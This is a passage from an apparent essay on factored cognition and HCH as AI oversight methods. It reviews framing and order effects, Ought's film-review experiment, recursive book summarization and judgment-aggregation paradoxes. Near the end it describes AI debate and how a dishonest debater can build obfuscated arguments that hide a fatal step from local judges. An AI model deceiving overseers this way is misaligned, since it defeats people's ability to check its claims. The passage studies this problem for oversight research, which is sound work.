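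P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Unpacking a hypothesis H, or describing it in more detail, tends to bring more evidence to mind and so raises its support, s(H). Unpacking the alternative hypothesis A lowers the judged probability of H.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone is asked how likely a new transit line is to open late. If the support for a late opening is 3 and the support for opening on time is 7, the judged probability of a delay is 30%. If the question instead mentions bad ground, strikes, lawsuits and other causes, support for a delay might rise to 5, and the probability to 5/12, or about 42%. If four nodes each take one of these causes and estimate the chance that it will be the main cause of a delay, they might answer 15%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Only one cause can be the main one, so the estimates can be added. They total 60%, twice the probability given by the person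 who considered the event as a whole.

People may take the longer question as a hint, assuming that a researcher who mentions strikes has a reason to worry about them. Tversky and Koehler tested this explanation with a question about family size. Each person's own phone number supplied the number of children, through its final digit, and the person then guessed how common families of that size are among married couples. Chance picked the digit, so it gave no hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

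The answer also depends on whether people judge the details together or separately. Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), which summarized the fault-tree research for the US Department of Defense, reports that listing more causes within a branch had little effect on people's estimates, but presenting the branch as two branches made it seem more important. This is a problem for factored cognition, in which people judge the pieces separately. If one node finds three risks in design A and a more diligent node finds eight in design B, B may look more dangerous only because more people have worked on its risks.

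A fixed discount for the number of pieces wouldn't solve the problem. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the probabilities of an event and its opposite can add up to less than 100% as well as more, whereas support theory implies that they add up to exactly 100%. Somebody correcting the total would therefore need to know whether it was too high or too low. She could avoid part of the problem by asking one node for the overall probability and using the separate estimates only to divide it up, but then the answer would depend mostly on the holistic judgment.

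### Which question comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found these effects even among professional philosophers. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups a series of hypothetical moral cases in different orders. The cases concerned familiar philosophical distinctions, such as whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and whether harm as a side effect is more acceptable than harm as a means. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups', and it substantially changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

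This last result matters for a tree that works upwards from cases to principles. When a node judges several cases and then states a principle, the principle may depend on which case she read first. The reader above her sees only the principle. Giving each case to a fresh copy would stop one case from affecting the judgment of the next, but whoever combines the answers still has to read them in some order.

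In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) also tested the effect of wording, using a well-known problem in which people choose between two responses to a disease. People's preferences change depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost, even though the numbers are the same. Philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider variants of the case or other ways of describing it did not reduce the effect of wording or of order. A draft of the paper, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, adds that even high levels of academic expertise did not appear to help.

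Order can matter even if nobody's judgment is swayed by what came before. Suppose three nodes separately consider three claims about the transit system:

- Ridership will double.
- If ridership will double, the city should build design B.
- The city should build design B.

The answers at the three nodes are yes, yes and no. Each may be reasonable, but they can't all be right. Suppose the claims are taken in sequence and earlier answers overrule later ones. If the sequence starts with the first two claims, both are accepted and the conclusion is that the city should build B. If it starts with the third, the conclusion is that the city should not build B, and one of the other two claims has to be given up.

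In 2004 the political theorist Christian List proved that the outcome of such a sequence depends on the order exactly when the decider's initial views on the separate claims violate certain conditions of rationality. This applies to a single person as well as to a group, though majority voting can produce such views in a group even when every member is consistent. A person who notices the clash can reopen all three answers and give up the one she trusts least, instead of keeping whichever came first. The same is possible in a tree only if all three answers go to somebody with the authority to reopen them.

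### Asking how to ask

A defender of HCH can reply that people in the tree can question its starting point. Before dividing the transit question, the person at the top can ask how to divide it, what a critic would say she had left out, and whether the question itself is loaded. Christiano's early hope for considered judgment rested partly on this ability. The person at the top can also divide the question in several ways and compare the answers.

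If all the divisions the judge tries lead to design A, she has some reason to think that the choice of division didn't matter, though not a very strong one, since they may all have left out the same consideration. If they lead to different answers, she can look for the cause, and sometimes she will find a mistake, such as a division that counted construction costs twice or left out maintenance. Once she corrects it, the answer no longer depends on the division in that way.

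The disagreement between topics and districts is harder to remove because it contains no arithmetical mistake. To settle it, the person at the top has to decide whether wins on two topics across the city can outweigh a clear loss in two districts. This question about fairness also has a particular wording and can be divided in more than one way. Suppose she uses each division to decide which division to use. Comparing the two procedures by usefulness, cost and risk might favour dividing by topic, if that is simpler to carry out. Asking each district which procedure it prefers might favour dividing by district, since East and West both want B and that procedure gives it to them. Each division would then support its own use, and the tree would again have two stable answers. A vote among many divisions doesn't help much, because somebody has to choose which divisions to include, and near-copies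 of one division could outvote the rest.

Moving the dependence up a level is still useful if the new question is easier or if the move exposes a hidden choice. City officials learn more from being told that the verdict depends on how much each district counts than from being told only "A". But this identifies a disagreement about values without resolving it.

The reflective judge also has to start from some wording and some list of considerations, and the studies of philosophers give little reason to think that she is immune to the influence of either. Those studies involved only a short delay, so they don't settle how she would do after years of thought. A fair comparison would give the judge and the tree the same bad start, such as a diagram with half its branches missing, and measure how far each one's final verdict was from the verdict it would have reached with the full diagram.

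The tree should have the advantage when wording or order distorts the answer. It can give the original question to one copy and a different version to a second copy who has never seen the original, whereas the philosophers who were encouraged to consider other descriptions had already read one. The judge probably has the advantage when a consideration is missing. If she spends years in the city, she may see the low-lying stations flood without ever having asked about flooding. A copy sent to count passengers there during a flood would see the water too, but she would have to realize that it mattered to the root question, which she might never have read.

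## What is lost when each judge sees only a part

Factored evaluation deliberately withholds context so that each judge has little to read and can check a step without mastering the whole subject. Researchers can find out what is lost by comparing the local judges with someone who has read everything. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and colleagues, reports such a comparison. It was published in January 2020 by Ought, the group behind the programmers' relay.

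### Ought's film reviews

For each of 51 Roger Ebert film reviews, an Ought employee read the whole text and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. She had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. She then built a case for the claim, even if she thought it was false. Another person who had read the full review picked out quotations that undermined the case.

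Each case came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. Nobody was supposed to see the review or more than one step of the same case.

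At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if the combined estimate was above a chosen threshold, and one failed step was enough to reject the whole claim.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees. It restricted its analysis to the 49 trees with enough judgments on every step, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were correct on 20 of 51. The table shows the results under the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%.

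| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims on which the judges agreed with the person who had read the review. The columns for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees instead of the stated 49, so the three columns don't cover quite the same set.

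At depth 2, the local judges agreed with the full reader on 34 of 49 claims. Rejecting every claim unread would have agreed on 25. In nearly all the disagreements, the local judges rejected a true claim. This suited Ought, which cared most about not accepting false ones.

Even this modest result is probably too favourable, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. At depth 2, it used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so one very low estimate could get a claim rejected. Raising the threshold to 29% lowered accuracy to 0.67. Accuracy was 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75%. Precision was only 0.60 in both cases. Strict settings worked best because the judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. The average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even when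 the claim was false.

The employees who wrote the claims also built the supporting cases, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to pick claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some judges worked on several steps of the same tree, although Ought discarded their judgments if they said this had affected them. The experiment therefore shows that local judges can catch some bad arguments, but not how often they would agree with a full reader about claims that someone else had chosen.

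### Context that won't fit in a quotation

Ought then looked at individual mistakes, using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. It counted 12 true claims that the judges rejected and nine false claims that they accepted, although its published rates imply eight accepted false claims.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who saw only these quotations could reasonably take the activists for teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, which anyone reading the whole review could work out from remarks such as the one that a member had finished college.

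Ought describes the general pattern with a claim S, a short quotation q and the full text t:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

In some cases, a slightly longer quotation would have corrected the impression. In others, the correction was spread across a review of about 5,000 characters, too widely for a short rebuttal to convey it. As an invented example, suppose the quotation makes the claim 60% likely, and eight independent remarks elsewhere in the review each divide the odds in its favour by 1.4. Someone who reads all eight and reasons correctly ends up at about 9%. A judge who reasons just as well, but sees only the two remarks the rebuttal has room to quote, ends up at 43%.

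In another case, the problem was something missing from the review. The claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. The judges accepted the claim, but the reviewer had welcomed the spread of the film's artistic view of history. The person writing the rebuttal could use only quotations, and a quotation can't show that the reviewer never made a particular point.

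Missing context can also make judges reject a true claim. One paragraph in a film review describes Ruth, a decent woman who silently endures one unpleasant encounter after another: an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a man in traffic whose truck spews smoke, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. Anyone who reads the whole paragraph can tell that the reviewer likes the film, though no single sentence is much evidence of whether the film is good. A judge who receives only two or three of the sentences sees only unpleasant events, and may reject the claim that the reviewer likes the film.

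### When a part is enough

A judge can answer from part of the text if nothing in the rest would change her answer. She also needs to recognize when her part is not enough. If she is looking for a film's running time and her paragraph doesn't mention it, she can say so, and someone else will find it. The activists' age was harder to judge because the quotations seemed to answer the question.

In *ChunkRank*, Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026) tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, answers questions as well from separate pieces of a document as from the whole. They had the model answer each question from each piece separately and kept the first answer it gave. On two sets of 100 questions that a single passage could answer, this worked as well as showing the model the whole document (36% correct against 35%, and 59% against 57%). On 136 questions that required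 facts from several passages, the model got 34.6% right from the pieces and 55.1% from the whole document. Some of that gap comes from the test's design, because they deliberately split short documents into very small pieces for these questions, and their rule could only select one local answer, not combine several.

When the relevant facts are in several places, local work can still succeed if each judge's short report contains what the person combining them will need. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If each worker reports only the second-smallest number in one piece of the list, the method can fail, because the right number may be the smallest in its piece. The method always works if each worker reports the two smallest numbers.

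No short report of this kind is enough to find the median, since any number in a piece might be the middle one of the whole list. But the person at the top can find it by asking more than once. Suppose all the numbers are between 1 and a million. She asks each worker how many are below 500,000, adds up the replies, and asks again about a higher or lower number depending on the total. About 20 rounds are enough, although nobody sees more than one piece of the list.

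She could do the same with the film review by asking about each paragraph, "What does this suggest about the activists' age?" A tree can therefore collect evidence spread through a text if someone knows what to ask for and people report weak evidence instead of leaving it out. The difficult cases are those in which only someone who has read the whole text would think to ask the question.

### Summaries of summaries

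The best-known attempt to apply such a tree to a long text is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), written at OpenAI, where Christiano was one of the team's managers. The team used versions of GPT-3 that could process only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. They cut each book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens, had a model summarize each piece, and then had it summarize groups of these summaries until only one summary was left.

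To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but on average they scored well below the human summaries. Summaries of whole books scored much lower than summaries at any single step. The people rating a step compared the summary only with the text the model had received, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier summary's mistakes could score well.

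Some mistakes came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model, which saw only the passage, reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried that small signs of growing love or resentment, scattered through a novel, may each be too minor for a chapter summary even if together they are what the book is about. Similarly, a detail in a detective story may matter only because of something in a later chapter.

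The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from dividing the books, because no version of the model read a whole book at once. The human readers did, but they were also much better readers than the model. Moving the places where the text was cut changed the summaries significantly, which suggests that the division itself mattered. The six non-fiction books took six of the top 11 places in the ratings of model summaries, perhaps because non-fiction more often states its main points outright.

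### Keeping context out on purpose

Isolation can also protect a judge from misleading information. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They studied whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

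The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. In the ordinary step-by-step version, it wrote out its reasoning before answering. In another version, it wrote and answered subquestions in one continuous text, where it could see everything. In the factored version, a separate call to the model answered each subquestion without seeing the original question, and a final call combined the answers.

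| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions, shared context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Accuracy barely fell when the model wrote subquestions but could still see the whole question. It fell another 3.8 points when the model answered each subquestion in a separate context. The model got 79.7% right when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so with separate contexts it kept only a third of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. Some of the loss came from subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question. The model sometimes asked these again without fixing them.

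In return, the answers depended more on the written reasoning, as the effect of planted mistakes shows. Using separate calls also made the answers much less sensitive to a user's wrong suggestion, because the calls that answered the parts never saw it. The remaining drop of 9.2 points is probably due to the calls that divided the question and chose the final answer, which did see the suggestion. Isolation did not help when the correct answer in all the worked examples was "A", a bias that left the three methods about equally unaffected.

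These questions were mostly about facts the model might already know, so we can learn little from them about evidence spread through a long text. But they do show that a local judge may lack context that would have misled her. A reflective judge has to notice such influences and discount them herself.

### What models that read more have changed

Wu and colleagues had to divide novels into parts because their model could not process a whole one at once. As Nautiyal and colleagues note, some recent models accept a million tokens or more, which is enough for several novels. Researchers can therefore compare how the same model reads a novel in parts and as a whole.

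Xu and colleagues did this with texts of up to 128,000 tokens. They write the share of the ideal score that a divided system keeps as a product:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_aggregator × ρ_model.

The task term is the share that the best possible combiner could keep if every worker sent the best report the format allowed. The other two terms cover the actual combiner's failings and the workers' mistakes. If the task term is low, better workers won't help, because the report format can't hold the information that matters. Xu and colleagues could not measure the terms directly, so they inferred them from how scores changed with the size of the pieces.

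Dividing the text made little difference when a model had to look up a single entry. It helped with finding numbers, answering questions and writing summaries, where a weaker model reading in pieces often beat a stronger one reading everything at once. It failed when the model had to use clues from many scenes to name a character whose name was hidden throughout a script. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens helped little overall. An overlap restores what was lost at the cuts, but it can't bring together clues from distant scenes.

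These results make the undivided reading a less secure standard, because a model given the whole text can still lose track of what it has read. Xu and colleagues prove that dividing a long enough text must give better results if the undivided reader's losses grow more than in proportion to length and the divided system's do not. Even if both conditions hold, the required length may be greater than that of any text people care about. The experiments used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and the newer model that Nautiyal and colleagues tested gained nothing from division on questions that a single passage could answer.

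The best size for a piece has also grown. On one set of questions, it was between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the model, while Wu and colleagues used about 600. A piece of 8,000 tokens would usually contain enough of the chapter to show that the hand in *Pride and Prejudice* was for a dance, but it might not contain all the small signs of resentment in a long novel.

### The cost of giving context back

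Ought suggested using a larger tree for indirect evidence, like that in the paragraph about Ruth. Judges at some nodes could discuss what each incident implies about the reviewer's attitude, and a judge at another could consider whether the incidents together amount to praise. But Ought's depth-2 trees used about 32 judgments each, compared with seven at depth 1, and did not clearly improve the results. A larger tree also has more steps that can fail, which matters a great deal if one failure is enough to reject the claim.

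In the cases of the activists and the film banned in China, Ought proposed letting people write rebuttals in their own words. Someone could then say that the activists are adults, or that the review never praises the spread of the film's politics. But a judge who hasn't read the review can't tell whether this is true. The rebuttal needs its own evidence, and perhaps a counter-rebuttal, with more people to judge both. Without these checks, the local judges would be taking the word of someone who has read the whole text. Ought did not test either remedy.

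Another option is to pass context along. Wu and colleagues gave the model summaries of earlier parts of the book with each new piece. The summaries took up space that the model also needed for the new text, and giving it the earlier text in full made the results worse. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes a related method that carries one summary through the whole book and updates it after each piece. The pieces then can't be processed in parallel, as they can in a tree, so the work is slower, and an early misunderstanding can affect everything that follows. With both methods, the reader of chapter one still lacks any clue that appears in chapter thirty, unless somebody goes back.

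People can also pass down the root question. Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 questions about books and film scripts. When the model was given the question at every step, 29 of the questions could be answered correctly from its final summary, compared with 10 when it summarized without the question. But the model has to go through the whole text again for every new question. The study of separate contexts points to another drawback, since any misleading suggestion in the question would reach every node.

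Wu and colleagues also considered letting people return to the original text when summaries were confusing or contradictory, but left this for later because their models had limited reading space. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried something similar with Meta's Llama 3.1 models on court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens. Repeatedly merging summaries can amplify details the model has made up, so they added passages from the source at each merge. This improved accuracy on automatic measures, though some of these compare the summary directly with the source and may therefore favour wording close to the original. The added passages also take up reading space. The system first selected passages within each piece of the text, and later merges could choose only from those, so a small sign of resentment missed at the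 first stage could not be recovered from the source later.

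## How accepted parts combine into a rejected whole

Even when a tree divides the question sensibly and every node has enough context to answer well, reasonable local answers can combine into a conclusion that hardly anyone who gave them would accept.

### Three judges and a contract

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) borrow an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q).

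| | p: valid contract? | q: breach? | p and q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for liability and a majority rejects liability. This is the *discursive dilemma*. It arises because different majorities support p and q, and only Judge 1 belongs to both. The defendant loses if the court decides by the votes on p and q, but wins if it decides by the votes on liability.

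Sometimes nobody is in the majority on every question. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore wins by two votes to one, but all three employees oppose giving up the pay rise.

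Most trees work like a vote on the conditions, and nobody asks the nodes about the result. A tree could therefore return a conclusion that every node would have voted against, and the person at the top would have no sign of it. If she did find out, she could reason backwards from the nodes' opposition, just as the employees might take their unanimous opposition as evidence that one of the three conditions does not hold.

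### The impossibility theorem

Replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved this for any group of two or more people whose questions include p, q and "p and q". They asked for an aggregation rule that meets three conditions:

- It works whatever the members think, provided that each member's own views are in logical order (*universal domain*).
- It gives the same result if the members swap views with each other, so nobody's opinion has special weight (*anonymity*).
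- It treats all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same answer from the group (*systematicity*).

They also wanted the group to accept either a proposition or its negation, but never both, and to accept whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted. Their theorem states that no rule can meet all their conditions.

The table above contains most of the proof. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". A rule that depends only on the number of supporters, and treats all propositions alike, must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none, the group has rejected "not both", so it must accept "both". But p follows from "both", and the group has not accepted p.

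For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both, so that each proposition gains one supporter per pair. For even groups, they split the members equally over "p and q", which forces the rule to accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither. The proof doesn't rely on majority voting, so it also covers a rule that requires two-thirds of the votes.

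Any way out requires giving something up. The group can let one person decide everything, which gives up anonymity, or let the votes on p and q settle the conclusion, as most trees do, which gives up systematicity. List and Pettit accept that systematicity is a demanding condition, and it seems the easiest of the three to give up. But the members then have to agree on which propositions are the premises, and starting from the conclusion can give a different result, as with the three claims about the transit system.

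The group could instead require a very large majority and leave some questions open. With k questions, it never contradicts itself if it accepts only propositions that more than (k − 1)/k of the members support. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so even if different members reject each one, at least one member accepts them all. Her views are consistent, so the accepted set is too. With three judges and three questions, however, the rule requires unanimity, and the court in the table would leave all three questions open.

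Sometimes the members' views are similar enough for majority voting to produce consistent group views. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents are on the other. The person in the middle is then on the winning side of every vote, so the group's views are the same as hers. Since her views are consistent, the group's are too.

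In a tree, different nodes usually have the final say on different questions. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, show that this arrangement can conflict with the modest requirement that the group accept whatever its members unanimously accept. The conflict can arise with only two nodes. The node that decides p accepts it and thinks q is false, while the node that decides q accepts it and thinks p is false. Both nodes are certain that p and q are not both true, yet the tree accepts p and q.

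### When the voters are copies of one person

HCH might seem to escape the dilemma, because the theorem requires a rule that can handle any mixture of views. If identical copies of one person read the same material and respond identically, every row of the table is the same. The majority's views are then that person's own, so they are consistent if she is.

But trees exist largely so that copies can read different things. Suppose the first copy reads the signed contract and the buyer's complaint. The second reads the contract and delivery records that suggest the seller did nothing wrong. The third reads the complaint and a letter that casts doubt on the signature. They could easily vote like the three judges, even though they would agree if each read all four documents.

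Copies can also disagree by chance. Suppose the person is unsure about the case, so that each copy has a 60% chance of accepting p and, independently, a 60% chance of accepting q. Among a thousand copies, about 600 will accept p and 600 will accept q, but only about 360 will accept both. Adding copies makes it more certain that a majority will accept each premise and that a majority will reject the conclusion. Voting made the long chains of puzzle moves more reliable because each move had a right answer, which most calls produced. Here it produces a firm "yes" to two questions that the person herself has serious doubts about.

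If the 60% reflects how confident she should be in each premise, the majority is right to reject the conclusion, since the probability that p and q are both true is only 36%. The vote on each premise recorded "probably" as "yes", so combining the results left out the doubt.

### A hundred steps, each almost certain

A single careful person can be in a similar position. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines an author who believes every statement in her new book. Readers have found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each of her beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

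Makinson's tentative answer was that a set of beliefs may fail to be rational even if each belief in it is rational. He saw that this was unwelcome, because the author would have to change some of her beliefs to make the set rational but has no idea which ones. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he took the example to show that it is unreliable to go from several uncertain conclusions to the claim that all of them hold, though he partly rehabilitated this step as a "lossy" rule.

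Probabilities make the author's position less mysterious. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that every step is right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

A node who looks at any one step should accept it. Someone who considers the whole argument should bet that it contains a mistake.

If the steps are not independent, the chance that all of them are right can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. It is 0.99 when all the mistakes happen together. For example, every step might rely on the same translation of a document, which has a 1% chance of being wrong and making every step false. The chance is 0 when the mistakes never coincide. For example, in a lottery with a hundred tickets and exactly one winner, each step could be the claim that a different ticket will lose. Each claim is 99% likely to be true, but one of them is certain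 to be false. The average number of false steps is one whether the chance of a flawless argument is 0, 0.37 or 0.99.

Copies of one person probably make many of their mistakes together, which would put the true figure above 0.37. But a node who sees only one step can't tell how mistakes in that step relate to mistakes in the others. Somebody has to compare the steps, or at least find out which sources and assumptions they share.

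Several common aggregation rules do not check whether the argument as a whole is likely enough to be free of mistakes. In the table below, the nodes give every step a 99% chance of being correct, and the person at the top wants to accept the argument only if it is at least 95% likely to contain no mistakes.

| Aggregation rule | Result | Accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the steps | 100 of 100 pass | yes |
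| Reject if any step is below 95% | no step fails | yes |
| Average of the estimates | 99% | yes |
| Product of the estimates, assuming independence | 37% | no |
| Add up the chances of a mistake, assuming nothing | guaranteed chance of 0% | no |

Rejecting an argument if any step fails offers little protection against many small doubts, though the rule was strict in Ought's experiment with film reviews. To guarantee 95% certainty for the whole argument without assuming independence, the chances of a mistake in the hundred steps must add up to no more than 5%, so each step has to be 99.95% certain. Assuming independence hardly lowers this requirement. People probably can't distinguish 99% from 99.95% reliably enough for such a threshold to mean much.

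The product is not always the right answer either, because it gives the chance that the argument has no mistakes, and a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it contains one. If the hundred statements are separate reasons for the same conclusion, one false statement may hardly matter, and the author's book can be good despite an error on page 200. A mathematical proof, however, needs all its steps. The person choosing the rule therefore has to know how the parts support the whole, and she can't learn that from the nodes' estimates alone.

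### Two sensible choices and a worse total

A combination can go wrong even when nobody is mistaken about a fact. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two imaginary decisions about money and asked them to look at both before choosing.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| 1 | B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
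| 2 | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| 2 | D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

The most popular pair was A and D, which 73% of the students chose. Only 3% chose B and C. But the outcomes add up as follows:

- A and D: a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760.
- B and C: a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

Choosing B and C is $10 better in both cases. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 students the two totals, all of them chose B and C.

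Each choice is easy to defend by itself. B is worth $250 on average, so someone who takes A gives up $10 for certainty. C and D both lose $750 on average, but D offers a chance of losing nothing. But someone who takes A and also takes D faces an uncertain total anyway, so she has given up $10 for a certainty she doesn't get.

Economists call this habit of judging each decision as if it stood alone *narrow bracketing*. People still do it when real money is at stake, though estimates of how often vary. When Tversky and Kahneman divided the amounts by 50 and let one participant in ten play for money, 60% still chose A and D. Rabin and Weizsäcker ran a similar test in London for *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009). Their 53 participants chose between amounts such as a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of £10, and knew that both results would count towards their pay. Of these participants,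 28% chose A and D. Another 45 participants chose from the combined totals of all four possible pairs, and none of them picked A and D.

Many of the remaining 72% in London may also have considered each decision separately, without thinking about the total. They chose B and D, which is not strictly worse than any other pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker used a statistical model of their larger American survey to estimate that people made about 89% of the decisions separately. This figure is less certain than the 28%, because the model assumes that everybody has the same attitude to risk.

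In that survey, which used imaginary money, 66% of respondents chose A and D when they saw the original amounts as two separate decisions, and 6% did when they saw the totals. For a different set of gambles, 29% chose the strictly worse pair even when they saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this. In all these comparisons, different people saw the separate decisions and the totals, so the results don't show any individual changing their mind. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that most people who chose A and D would reject the pair if they saw the totals.

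B is the same gamble as D with $1,000 added to each outcome. Someone who takes A and D pays $10 on average to avoid the gamble in one choice, then accepts it in the other, where avoiding it would have cost nothing on average. If she swapped her choices, she would bear the same risk and have $10 more. The result doesn't depend on these amounts. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that this can happen to almost anyone who brackets narrowly. If the amount a person would pay to avoid a gamble changes when every outcome rises by the same sum, some pair of independent choices will lead her to a strictly worse total.

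Narrow bracketing is a greater problem for HCH than the discursive dilemma is, because it can arise without disagreement between copies. One copy can decide about the gain and another about the loss, each as the original person would, and the tree ends up with A and D. Telling each copy about the other's decision probably wouldn't prevent this, since Tversky and Kahneman's students saw both decisions together.

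The nodes could pass up their options instead of their choices and let the person at the top compare the totals. With two decisions she has four totals to compare, but with twenty she has more than a million. She could also tell every node to put the same price on avoiding a given gamble, for example by always taking the option with the highest average payoff. Rabin and Weizsäcker show that people whose price for avoiding a gamble never changes can't make this mistake. Nodes that take the highest average would choose B and be indifferent between C and D. But they would no longer decide as the person herself would if she were asked about one gamble.

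### Where the fault lies

One can find out why a tree and its judge disagree by asking what change would remove the disagreement. With the gambles, the aggregation rule is addition, which is the only correct way to combine sums of money. Only different local choices can help, so the parts are at fault, even though each looked sensible. The same is true of the copies who read different documents about the contract, since their answers would no longer conflict if they shared what they had read.

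In the hundred-step case, the local answers don't need revising. Each step is 99% likely to be right, but a rule that only counts passes ignores the remaining 1% chance of error at every step. The thousand hesitant copies have the same problem. A better rule would use the copies' doubts in judging the conclusion, along with whatever they know about how those doubts are related.

The contract case may involve neither kind of fault. Three judges can read the same file carefully and still disagree, and whichever vote the court follows, it has to overrule a majority on something. Local answers can also be right about every part of a whole that should be rejected, if the value of the whole depends on how the parts combine, as some moral philosophers believe it does. If the reflective judge read the contract file, she would reach a consistent view, perhaps the same as Judge 2's. If she agreed with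 Judge 2, she would disagree with the majority about the breach, but that alone would not show that the court had reasoned badly.

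## Errors that no local check finds

Combining the nodes' doubts correctly helps only if the nodes can tell which steps to doubt. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments where the nodes can't. They were testing AI debate, a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges only the small claims on which the dispute depends. With people in place of the AI systems, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake somewhere in it. The opponent knew the conclusion was false, but neither debater could say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

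### One false step in a thousand

A computer can quickly show that a number several hundred digits long isn't prime, but if the number is the product of two large primes, nobody knows a practical way to find them. Someone who wants to argue that such a number is prime can divide the range where its smaller factor must lie into ten blocks, each equally likely to contain it, and claim of each block that it contains no factor. Nine of the ten claims are true. If he divides each block into ten, and each of those into ten again, he has 1,000 claims, of which 999 are true.

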